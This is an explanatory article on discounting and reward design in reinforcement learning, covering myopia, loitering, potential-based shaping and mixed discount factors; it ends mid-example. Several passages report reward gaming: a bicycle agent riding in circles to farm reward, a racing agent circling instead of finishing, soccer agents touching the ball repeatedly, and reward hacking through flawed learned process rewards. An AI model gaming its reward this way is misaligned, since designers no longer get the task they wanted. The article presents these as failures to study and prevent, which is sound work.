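# Mixing immediate and delayed rewards in reinforcement learning, and the risk of myopia

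## What makes a learning agent short-sighted or too patient?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, with numerical rewards as feedback. The program, called the agent, operates in an environment such as a board game, a simulated robot or a conversation. At each step, the agent observes the current state of the environment, such as the position on the board, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is called a policy, and it maps each state to an action or to a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward overall.

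An agent may have to accept less reward now to make a larger reward possible later. Whether it makes this trade-off as its designer would like depends on how the training objective weighs rewards at different delays and on whether the agent ever learns about the later ones.

### Return, value and discounting

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises its return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onward. Usually each reward in the sum carries a weight that shrinks with delay:

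Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the rewards 1, 0 and 4 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. The recursive form Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁ gives the same result. Calculated backwards from the last step, the returns are 4, then 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Many learning algorithms use this recursion because it lets them learn from one observed reward plus an estimate of the return from the next step.

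Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the algorithms work with expected returns. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a particular policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Suppose going left earns 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, going right always earns 5, and either move ends the episode (one complete run of the task). The action values are 7 for left and 5 for right. If the policy goes left 80 per cent of the time, the state's value is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6.

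According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the discount factor γ keeps the return finite when a task has no end and puts more weight on rewards that come soon. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so there is a mild incentive to finish sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.95, the interaction then lasts about 20 steps on average, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second.

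That figure of 20 is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it as a rule of thumb for how many steps count towards the return, which is about 100 when γ = 0.99. The limit is soft, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its full weight and can still determine the agent's choice if it is large enough.

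In biology and economics, a discount rate often represents something in the world, such as the risk of dying before the reward arrives, but the match is poor. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares theories of patience across several fields, notes that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those of real humans and animals. In reinforcement learning the connection is even weaker, because designers mostly choose γ for computational convenience. The horizon an agent trains with may therefore differ from the one its designer cares about.

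### Per-step, sparse and delayed rewards

A per-step reward comes at, or soon after, the action that earned it. Rewards are dense when nearly every step has one, and sparse when they are zero at almost every step. A delayed reward arrives many steps after the actions that earned it, often only at the end of the episode. Researchers tend to conflate sparse and delayed rewards, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) object to in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With delayed rewards, actions may affect the outcome very often, but only late, whereas with sparse rewards most actions don't affect it at all.

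*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) measures sparsity by reward density, the share of possible transitions (moves from one state to the next) that carry more than the base reward. In its example map, 3 of 101 transitions do so, a density of about 0.03. Removing a few unrewarded transitions raises this density, yet an agent moving at random then reached the exit less often, so density alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In another experiment, density stayed fixed and only the delay varied. Agents in a grid world had to get past laser beams and received a bonus for each crossing, either at once or up to four steps late. They learned worse policies as the delay grew, even though four steps is very short compared with the delays in most applications.

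In the extreme case, the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode. Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, built such tasks from ordinary ones by setting every reward to zero except the last, which they set to the sum of all the original rewards. Moving a reward in time changes the objective unless γ is exactly 1. For example, if a pole-balancing task gives one point per step for 500 steps, the undiscounted total is 500 in both versions, but at γ = 0.99 the discounted total at the start of the episode is about 99 for the per-step version and about 3.3 for the delayed one.

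A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Training of these models has its own names for immediate and delayed rewards. A process reward scores an intermediate step of the reasoning. An outcome reward scores the final result, for instance 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise, so it is both sparse and delayed. The delay can be long because a conversation of several turns may involve more than 10,000 actions, by the paper's estimate, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning.

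According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are reliable and hard to exploit as long as the checker is trustworthy, but they do not directly show which steps helped. Process rewards do, but they usually come from a second learned model whose errors can allow reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

### Myopia and over-patience

Here, an agent is myopic if its actions give later outcomes less weight than the evaluation objective does, and over-patient if it gives up more immediate reward for later outcomes than that objective warrants. The evaluation objective is the return by which the designer judges the agent, and it may differ from the return the agent trains on. *POMRL* (2022), for example, uses one discount factor for evaluation and a lower one for planning. The same agent, with γ unchanged, can be myopic in a task that runs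 for a thousand steps and over-patient in one that stops after five.

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives examples of both errors. It scores policies by their undiscounted reward within a time limit and tests which training discount factor comes closest to the best possible score. In a task where a small loss precedes a large gain, high discount factors did best. In a second task, the agent had to collect objects of different sizes before time ran out. With a high discount factor, it took a long route to the large object first, while with a low one it went to the small object first and had enough time to collect everything. In a third task, an intermediate discount factor did best, but no value reached the best possible score.

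### Three sources of myopia

An agent can become myopic for several reasons. The training objective may underweight the future, for example through a discount factor that is too low, in which case neglecting a late reward is the correct solution to the problem the designer set. Or the objective may be sound, but the learner fails to connect the late reward with the early action that caused it, which is a failure of credit assignment. The agent may also never encounter the late reward during training, which is a failure of exploration and leaves it with no success to learn from.

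All three appear in a standard test task that Pignatelli and colleagues use to separate credit assignment from exploration. The agent must pick up a key, which later opens a door with a reward behind it. Suppose the door is 50 steps from the key. At γ = 0.8, the reward has only about a hundred-thousandth of its full weight when the agent reaches the key, so even an agent with perfect knowledge of the task would leave the key behind for a trivial gain elsewhere. At a high γ the key is worth taking, but an agent that has opened the door a few times by luck may still not learn this. Most credit-assignment methods use closeness in time as a proxy for cause, so they reinforce the last steps before the reward more readily than the pick-up that made it possible. An agent that wanders at random may also never carry the key to the door.

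Pignatelli and colleagues suggest looking at the agent's experience to tell whether a failure comes from exploration or credit assignment. If the experience contains enough successful episodes, exploration was sufficient and the remaining problem is credit assignment. How many are enough is an open question, so the test is clear mainly when there are none. In studies they cite, replaying rare successes more often brought large improvements, which offers some indirect support for the distinction.

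Clay and colleagues produced the exploration failure in language models by rewarding each model only for writing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already wrote it in about 3.5 per cent of attempts, learned the task after a plateau of 40 training steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. The difference is plausible, because the chance of seeing no success in a hundred attempts is 3 per cent at the larger model's starting rate and 61 per cent at the smaller model's. Changing the discount factor would not produce the missing successes, but a reward for near misses can help. Clay and colleagues found that when such a reward was informative enough, training could teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced beforehand. For the quotation, they based the reward on how many edits separated the model's text from the target. They call this reward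 dense, although it still arrives only once the text is complete.

### Two forks

The effect of the objective alone is easiest to see in tasks with nothing to explore and no chance of assigning credit wrongly. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes two such tasks. Each is a fork with a single choice and fixed rewards, so the value of each branch can be calculated by arithmetic.

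In the trap-jackpot fork, the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, and the right branch gives 200 after four steps, which has a discounted value of 200γ⁴. The right branch is worth more when 200γ⁴ > 10, or when γ exceeds the fourth root of 1/20, about 0.47. (Samiei and colleagues put the switch at 0.5, but their table lists γ only in steps of 0.1.) At this threshold the effective horizon is just under two steps, yet the agent is indifferent between taking 10 now and waiting four steps, because the jackpot is twenty times the immediate reward. If the delay were 100 steps, the threshold would rise to about 0.97. Above the threshold, raising γ further never reverses the choice.

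The hazard fork also offers 10 immediately on the left. On the right, the agent receives nothing at first, then +50, then −50, for a value of 50γ − 50γ². This exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

| γ | Jackpot branch, 200γ⁴ | Choice | Hazard branch, 50γ − 50γ² | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 10 now | 8.0 | 10 now |
| 0.4 | 5.12 | 10 now | 12.0 | hazard |
| 0.5 | 12.50 | jackpot | 12.5 | hazard |
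| 0.7 | 48.02 | jackpot | 10.5 | hazard |
| 0.8 | 81.92 | jackpot | 8.0 | 10 now |
| 1.0 | 200.00 | jackpot | 0.0 | 10 now |

If the designer counts all rewards equally, the hazard branch nets zero and the agent should take the 10. With γ = 0.2 it does, but only because it discounts the gain of 50 so heavily. Raising γ to 0.5 brings the agent's weights closer to the designer's but makes its behaviour worse. The gain now counts for 25 and the loss that follows for only 12.5, so the agent gives up the 10 for a branch that nets zero. At γ = 0.8 the loss counts for enough that the agent takes the 10 again. Partly correcting myopia can therefore make behaviour worse. A correct choice in a single test is also weak evidence of foresight, since the agents with γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8 choose the same branch at this fork but different branches at the other.

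Whether an agent is short-sighted or too patient also depends on the objective used to evaluate it. If the interaction has an even chance of ending after each step, γ = 0.5 is the right weighting and the hazard branch, with a value of 12.5, is the better choice. An agent trained with γ = 0.9 would be too patient, passing up a gain of 50 to avoid a later loss that may never come. Both forks assume a single discount factor. An agent that combines several can also become time-inconsistent, preferring a plan today that it will later prefer to abandon.

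In larger tasks, the best discount factor, γ, depends on how the rewards are distributed. Samiei and colleagues had agents collect 40 rewards in two clusters on a grid and tried ten values of γ. The best value was 0.938 for tight clusters, an effective horizon of 16 steps, and 0.969 for more scattered rewards, or 32 steps. It also rose when the rewards were sparser. In a task with a time-limited jackpot, the best horizon was about 128 steps. Because the best horizon varied so much, they proposed an algorithm that learns how to weight several horizons at once. Their main score was the undiscounted sum of rewards, which in theory favours γ = 1, but the agents that scored best on the clusters and the jackpot had all trained with a lower value.

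## When does a small reward at every step outweigh a large one at the end?

In the two forks above, the agent chose once between branches with fixed rewards. Many tasks instead give a small reward for every step the agent stays where it is, and a large one for finishing. If both rewards share one discount factor, a short calculation shows when the agent will never finish.

### The loitering threshold

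Suppose an agent can collect a reward b at every step for as long as it likes. It can also walk to a goal n steps away, earning nothing on the way, and receive a final reward R that ends the episode. Staying for ever is worth b + γb + γ²b + …, which sums to b/(1 − γ). Leaving now is worth γⁿR. The agent therefore leaves only if

γⁿR > b/(1 − γ)

With b = 0.1 and n = 20, the smallest final reward that draws the agent away depends on γ as follows.

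| γ | Value of staying, 0.1/(1 − γ) | Weight of the final reward, γ²⁰ | R must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 43.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.122 | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.358 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.818 | 12.2 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.980 | 102.0 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 gives the final reward more weight, but it also means that the final reward must be much larger to make the agent leave. Multiplying both sides of the condition by 1 − γ shows why. The agent leaves if (1 − γ)γⁿR > b, where the left side is what it loses by waiting one step and the right side is what it earns in that step. Waiting one step reduces the final reward's present value by 1 per cent at γ = 0.99, but by only 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the agent loses nothing by waiting, so any positive b keeps it in place for ever, however large R is.

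The threshold is lowest at γ = n/(n + 1), here about 0.952, and rises on either side. An agent offered R = 10 leaves only if γ is between about 0.885 and 0.987. Below that range, it stays because it gives the final reward little weight, which is myopia if the designer wants it to reach the goal. Above that range, it gives the final reward almost full weight, but stays because it also counts hundreds of small future rewards. This second failure is not myopia, and raising γ makes it worse. The agent is correctly maximising a sum that the designer did not intend, so the designer has to change the rewards.

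If the episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the agent can observe how much time is left, and γ = 1, the agent collects b until it has just enough time to reach the goal. It then leaves if R exceeds the nb it would earn by staying, which is only 2 in the example, and so finishes as late as it can.

### Circling bicycles and idle footballers

The best-known case of loitering comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote the paper's account of the first experiments. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of each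 circle headed towards the goal, so the agent collected the reward on every lap.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal makes a forward move worth +2, while a backward move is still worth −1. Moving forward and then back therefore yields a total of 1, and without discounting, enough repetitions add up to more than any goal reward. Discounting can hide this flaw. At γ = 0.99, moving back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going to the goal from the far end is worth about 103, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.999, moving back and forth is worth about 501, which is more than reaching the goal.

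Robot soccer produced a similar failure. Because goals are rare, a bonus for touching the ball can help guide the agent. But if the touches add up to more than a goal is worth, the agent stays beside the ball and touches it as often as possible. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a later example from a racing game, where the agent went round in circles instead of finishing the race.

### Step penalties and early exits

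A designer can discourage loitering by charging a penalty c for every step. If the agent reaches an exit with reward G after n steps, its return is

γⁿG − c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = γⁿ(G + c/(1 − γ)) − c/(1 − γ)

The last term is the same whatever the agent does. A step penalty therefore has the same effect on behaviour as raising the reward of every exit by c/(1 − γ), including exits the designer wants the agent to avoid.

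*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses a standard test grid in its experiments, with a penalty of 0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for lava. If the goal and the lava both end the episode and moves always go as intended, then at γ = 0.99 the penalty has the same effect as adding 0.04/0.01 = 4 to the reward at each exit. The agent therefore behaves as if the rewards were +5 for the goal and +3 for the lava. If it knows the way to both, it still heads for the goal unless the goal is at least 51 steps farther away than the lava, which cannot happen in a grid this small. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, it heads for the lava when the goal is just four steps farther away.

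An agent that has not yet found the goal is worse off, because its only alternative to the lava is to keep wandering. On the same scale, wandering forever is worth 0 and entering the lava is worth +3, so the agent may learn to end the episode quickly and never discover the goal. Greater patience again makes this error more likely. At the lower γ of 0.95, the penalty adds only 0.8 to the value of each exit, so the lava is worth −0.2 and wandering is the better choice.

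### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to make a task easier to learn, can therefore change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, for example an estimate of how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

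F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. A move to a state with sufficiently higher potential earns a positive bonus, and a move back costs the agent what it gained.

The proof only requires adding up the bonuses. Over three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In the general case, given by Grześ (2017) in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, the shaped return over N steps equals the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) does not depend on the agent's actions. If γᴺΦ(s_N) is zero, shaping lowers the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the others keep their ranking.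 The ranking of the others matters in practice because learners rarely reach the optimum.

Klassen presents the same result in terms of action values. Under shaping, Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for any policy. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it does not change how the actions compare.

In the bicycle example, Klassen gives the row of states the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now loses 3. One move forward and one back therefore give a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

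Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can guarantee that the best policy stays best only if the change to the rewards is based on a potential, multiplies all rewards by a positive factor, or adds the same constant to all of them. Another change, such as a step penalty or progress bonus, can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the small penalty in the lava grid was.

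### Two conditions

The cancellation works only if the bonus and the agent use the same discount factor. A common shortcut is to use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus for an agent that discounts at γ = 0.99. If the agent stays in a state with potential 10, the correct bonus is 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 per step, but the shortcut gives 0. The agent therefore receives 0.1 per step more than the correct bonus for waiting, the same amount as in the loitering example.

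The second condition concerns the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N). In a task without an end, this term shrinks to zero when γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In an episode that stops, it may favour one ending over another. Grześ gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for the first exit and 1,000γ for the second. The agent therefore picks the exit with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes nearly every discount factor used in practice.

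Grześ had earlier proposed removing the bonus on the final move, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the misleading difference in potential may already exist between the states just before the exits. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, does solve it. The final move then carries a bonus of −Φ(s), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. A state where one episode stops can keep its normal potential in episodes that pass through it.

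### Paying for the level of progress or for its change

A designer who can measure progress can reward the agent for its level of progress at every step or only for changes in that level. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid locomotion, compares the two and calls the first direct reward shaping. Rewarding the level recreates the loitering problem, with b equal to the progress so far. An agent that has done 90 per cent of a task receives 0.9 per step by waiting. If finishing ends the episode and γ = 0.99, a final reward one step away must exceed about 91 to make finishing better than waiting.

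*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on agents built from vision-language models. Each agent works through a series of images using tools such as text readers and object counters. An image disappears when the agent moves on, so the agent has to save notes and find them later. Each task has a list of subgoals with prerequisites, and after every action a program checks which subgoals the agent has met with valid evidence. Progress is essentially the share of subgoals met so far. The reward for each action is the resulting change in progress, minus a penalty for errors.

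In a task with ten equal subgoals and 32 actions, suppose the agent meets one subgoal at the fifth action. A reward for the change in the fraction of subgoals met gives 0.1 once. A reward for the level of that fraction gives 0.1 at each of the 28 actions from then on, or 2.8 in total. Chen and colleagues compare two error-free episodes. In one, the agent immediately meets every subgoal except the final answer and then waits. In the other, it advances steadily and finishes at the last action. In this task, the level reward totals 28.8 for the unfinished episode and 16.5 for the finished one, while the change reward totals 0.9 and 1.

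They also prove that, without discounting, a progress reward avoids rewarding loops only if it is a difference in potential. Let F(x, y) be the reward when progress moves from x to y, and require that F sums to zero over any sequence of moves that returns to its starting level. Write h(x) for F(0, x). Going from 0 to x and back must sum to zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0. Hence F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), which is the difference in the potential h.

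In the experiment, agents based on a 3-billion-parameter model had the same training budget and differed only in the progress reward. Strict completion means meeting every subgoal, including the answer.

| Progress reward | Strict completion, 500 main episodes | Strict completion, 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Level of progress | 22.6% | 12.0% |

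The 3.2-point gap between rewarding change and rewarding the level has a 95 per cent interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points. Rewarding the level did slightly worse than giving no progress reward, although the difference was six episodes in 500 and one in 200. On the main set, agents without a progress reward met a larger average share of subgoals than those rewarded for change, 54.1 against 51.8 per cent, even though they completed fewer tasks.

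The completion rates fit the loitering argument, but they alone cannot rule out another cause. The training method makes an action more likely whenever its reward is positive. Under the level reward, once the agent has met a few subgoals, nearly every action earns a positive reward, even useless ones, so the agent gets a poorer signal about which actions helped.

Unlike the bonus of Ng and colleagues, the progress reward in ViStep-RL can change which policy is optimal, because the potential does not return to zero at the end. Without errors, the rewards in an episode sum to the agent's final progress, so they are the objective itself rather than an addition to another one. For a larger model with 7 billion parameters, replacing a reward for only the final answer with this progress reward raised strict completion from 53.5 to 60.0 per cent on 200 episodes.

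Rewarding changes in a progress measure, rather than its level, also limits the damage from errors in the measure. If the measure is off by at most 0.1 at any time, the total reward for change is off by at most 0.2, however long the episode. If each step is rewarded for the level instead, the total can be off by up to 3.2 over 32 steps. This also matters for learned process rewards, which are prone to error.

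### Which dense rewards speed up learning

Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can help an agent learn by giving it a first guess at how good each state is. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping bonuses makes the same updates as one that has no bonuses but starts with action values set from the potential. An accurate guess helps a great deal. If Φ(s) is the true value of s under the best policy, every state has a shaped value of zero and the agent can identify the best action from its immediate shaped reward. This also makes shaping useful alongside a reduced horizon.

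*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) reaches a compatible conclusion from the theory of exploration. It studies agents that usually take the action they currently think best but, with a small probability ε, pick one at random. In its analysis of small environments, how quickly such an agent can discover a better policy depends on the policies' returns and on how often its random moves reach those policies. Shaping from a potential that is zero at the start and the end changes neither, so any gain in speed must come from the agent's initial value estimates.

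Extra rewards that change returns can make exploration much easier or leave it just as hard. Dann and colleagues compare three versions of a grid in which the agent has 13 steps, exactly enough to reach the goal without a detour. The best route is the same in all three. In the first version, only the goal gives a reward. In the second, there are also small rewards every few steps along the route, each given only on the first visit, so the agent gains nothing by circling. With four actions and ε = 0.1, three particular random moves in a row come up about once in 64,000 tries, whereas 13 in a row practically never do, so closely spaced rewards make the search feasible. In the third version, the small rewards lead to the wrong corner. The agent learns to follow them, and from there finding the goal takes about as long as with no small rewards.

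Sowerby and colleagues studied which rewards let an agent learn a known target behaviour fastest. In the lava grid, they drew about ten million reward functions at random and found 5,000 for which the target behaviour was optimal. They then trained agents on these with Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its estimate of each action's value after every step. The agents learned the behaviour at very different speeds depending on the reward function.

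Two properties of the rewards help to explain the differences. The first is the subjective discount, which Sowerby and colleagues define as the lowest discount factor at which the target behaviour is still optimal. Agents tend to learn faster when it is low, because the right action brings its benefit within fewer steps. The second is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A wide gap is easier to detect from noisy estimates. Sowerby and colleagues wrote a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find rewards with a low subjective discount and a wide action gap. In the lava grid, these rewards led to 88,364 correct choices in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the usual ones. However, an intermediate subjective discount worked better than the lowest possible one.

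In further tests on a row of 60 states with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95, the agent learned faster with a penalty of 1 per step than with a reward of 1 at the goal. Both rewards have the same best policy here because the goal is the only exit, but the action gap is about 0.0485 with the penalty and 0.0024 with the goal reward. The factor of 20 between them is 1/(1 − γ), as the formula for step penalties implies. Penalties also direct exploration. If all value estimates start at zero, each action the agent tries looks worse than those it has not tried, so it keeps trying new ones. With a reward only at the goal, every action looks equally good until the agent first reaches the goal.

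Sowerby and colleagues found that subgoal rewards helped only when they increased towards the goal. They made every third state a subgoal and first gave each the same reward of −0.7, compared with −1 for neighbouring states. The agent learned more slowly than it did with only the step penalty and a reward at the goal. When the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal, it learned much faster, and the subjective discount fell from about 0.95 to 0.82, which shortens the effective horizon from about 20 steps to under six.

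Giving every state its own reward lowered the subjective discount to 0.21, which corresponds to looking little more than one step ahead. All the intermediate rewards in that design were negative, so that no part of the route was more attractive than the goal. The agent learned much more slowly from a second reward function that was just as dense but had an action gap near zero. The linear program needs the target behaviour and the environment's transition probabilities as inputs, so a designer who does not yet know the right behaviour cannot use it directly. The tests also used small environments and relied almost entirely on Q-learning.

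## What happens when rewards with different discount factors are added together?

The loitering and shaping results above assume that all rewards share one discount factor, but some agents use several. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) mentions game-playing agents that discount the game's own rewards at one rate and a bonus for exploring at another. In operations research, *Mixed Criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz) points to planning problems that combine costs which fall at unrelated rates, such as the price of computer components and the cost of a maturing production process. The total of these discounted sums can favour a plan that the agent will abandon one step later.

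### Play today, work tomorrow

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a clear example. Each day an agent chooses between play and work. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. One day's choice does not affect the next day's options. The value of a plan is the discounted total from play plus the discounted total from work.

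| Plan | Total from play | Total from work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and tomorrow's work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so work is slightly better. Once tomorrow arrives, neither reward is discounted, so play is worth 0.5 and work only 0.3. An agent that replans every day therefore plays every day and ends up with 1.00, the worst result in the table.

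This agent is myopic by the standard of its own first-day objective, but not for any of the usual reasons. It has perfect information about the task, and its first-day objective favors work on every day after the first. It is myopic because it restarts both discount functions each morning, which restores play to full weight. A learner that estimates a separate action value for each reward and picks the action with the highest sum does the same. More training will not help, because playing now adds 0.5 and working now adds 0.3, whatever the learner expects to do later.

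### The impossibility theorem

Pitis asked whether another way of combining the two objectives would avoid the problem, and listed the conditions a reasonable method should satisfy. Each objective's preferences, and the combined ones, must obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so that each plan can be given a numerical value and gambles are ranked by their average value. Preferences must also be dynamically consistent, which means that the agent ranks tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow. If two plans are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination (Pareto indifference). The method must also work for any set of objectives, including ones with different discount factors, and each objective must have some influence on the result.

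Pitis proved that no method meets all these conditions if the combined preferences depend only on the current state. The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Given expected utility and Pareto indifference, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, with the same weights in every state (adding a constant makes no difference).

Now take two plans that begin with the same action and differ only from tomorrow. Let d₁ and d₂ be the advantage of plan A over plan B, as each objective will measure it tomorrow. Today those advantages count for γ₁d₁ and γ₂d₂. Dynamic consistency requires the combined advantage today to equal the combined advantage tomorrow times a single discount factor, γ*:

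w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂ = γ*(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

We can construct a pair of plans with d₁ = 0 and d₂ ≠ 0 by randomizing between a plan that scores higher on objective 1 and one that scores lower. The equation gives γ* = γ₂ for this pair and γ* = γ₁ for a pair with d₂ = 0 and d₁ ≠ 0. Both can hold only if γ₁ = γ₂.

In the example, playing tomorrow instead of working gains 0.5 in play reward and loses 0.3 in work reward. Evaluated tomorrow, the net advantage of playing is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Evaluated today, with play discounted by 0.5 and work by 0.9, it is 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02. No single positive discount factor γ* can produce this change, because multiplying +0.2 by a positive number cannot make it negative.

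### Weights that depend on the past

All the axioms can hold at once if the weights depend on the agent's history and each objective's weight is multiplied by that objective's discount factor after every step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. On the second day, the agent compares 0.25 for play with 0.27 for work, just as it did when it made the plan, and goes to work.

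This takes little memory, since the agent only adds one number per objective to its state and multiplies each by its γᵢ/γ* at every step. With constant discount factors, the numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent could track the time step instead. If the discount factors vary with the state or action, the agent needs the numbers themselves.

The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern every later decision. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, since preferences change and later decision-makers would be bound by their ancestors' preferences. One alternative is to treat all days alike and choose the best fixed policy, which in the example is to work every day. But this gives up playing on the first day, which would be worth an extra 0.20 to the first day's planner and would harm nobody later.

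One of the two compromises Pitis proposes is N-step commitment, in which the agent follows its plan for N steps and then resets the weights. In the example, it plays once every N days. Valued from the first day, this is worth slightly less than never playing when N = 8 (2.98), so the agent needs a longer commitment, such as N = 10 (3.04), to benefit.

The other compromise, historical discounting, lets old weights fade gradually. At each step, the new weight is η times the updated old weight plus 1 − η times the original weight, where η is between 0 and 1. With γ* = 0.9, work keeps a weight of 1, and the agent starts working once play's weight falls below 0.6. If η is above 0.9, the agent starts working after one day of play. If η is between 0.6 and 0.9, it takes longer to start, and if η is below 0.6, it never does.

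Pitis also tested an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten steps, it gradually shifts from valuing constant play to valuing an occasional day of play.

| η | Best behaviour | Value to the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
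| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first day's loss is only 0.002, but the agent takes 50 steps to adopt the new preferences. How long a delay is acceptable is a judgement about whose preferences should count. The theory also does not determine γ*. Its value does not affect behaviour when η = 1, because only the ratio between the weights matters, but it does with historical discounting. Pitis calls the choice of γ* a normative question and warns against settling it by whatever seems to work.

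### Adding a long-run average

Operations researchers had encountered related problems decades earlier. In *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992) combined a discounted sum, which favours the short term, with the long-run average reward per step, which is unaffected by rewards in any finite period. They found that randomized policies can outperform fixed deterministic ones, that policies which change over time can do better still, and that an optimal policy may not exist.

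A small example shows how an optimum can fail to exist. An agent receives 1 per step until it switches, which it can do at any step. It loses 2 in the step when it switches and receives 2 at every step afterwards. Its objective gives equal weight to its average reward per step and its discounted sum of rewards, with a discount factor γ of 0.5. The discounted sum is multiplied by 1 − γ so that a steady 1 per step scores 1 on both measures.

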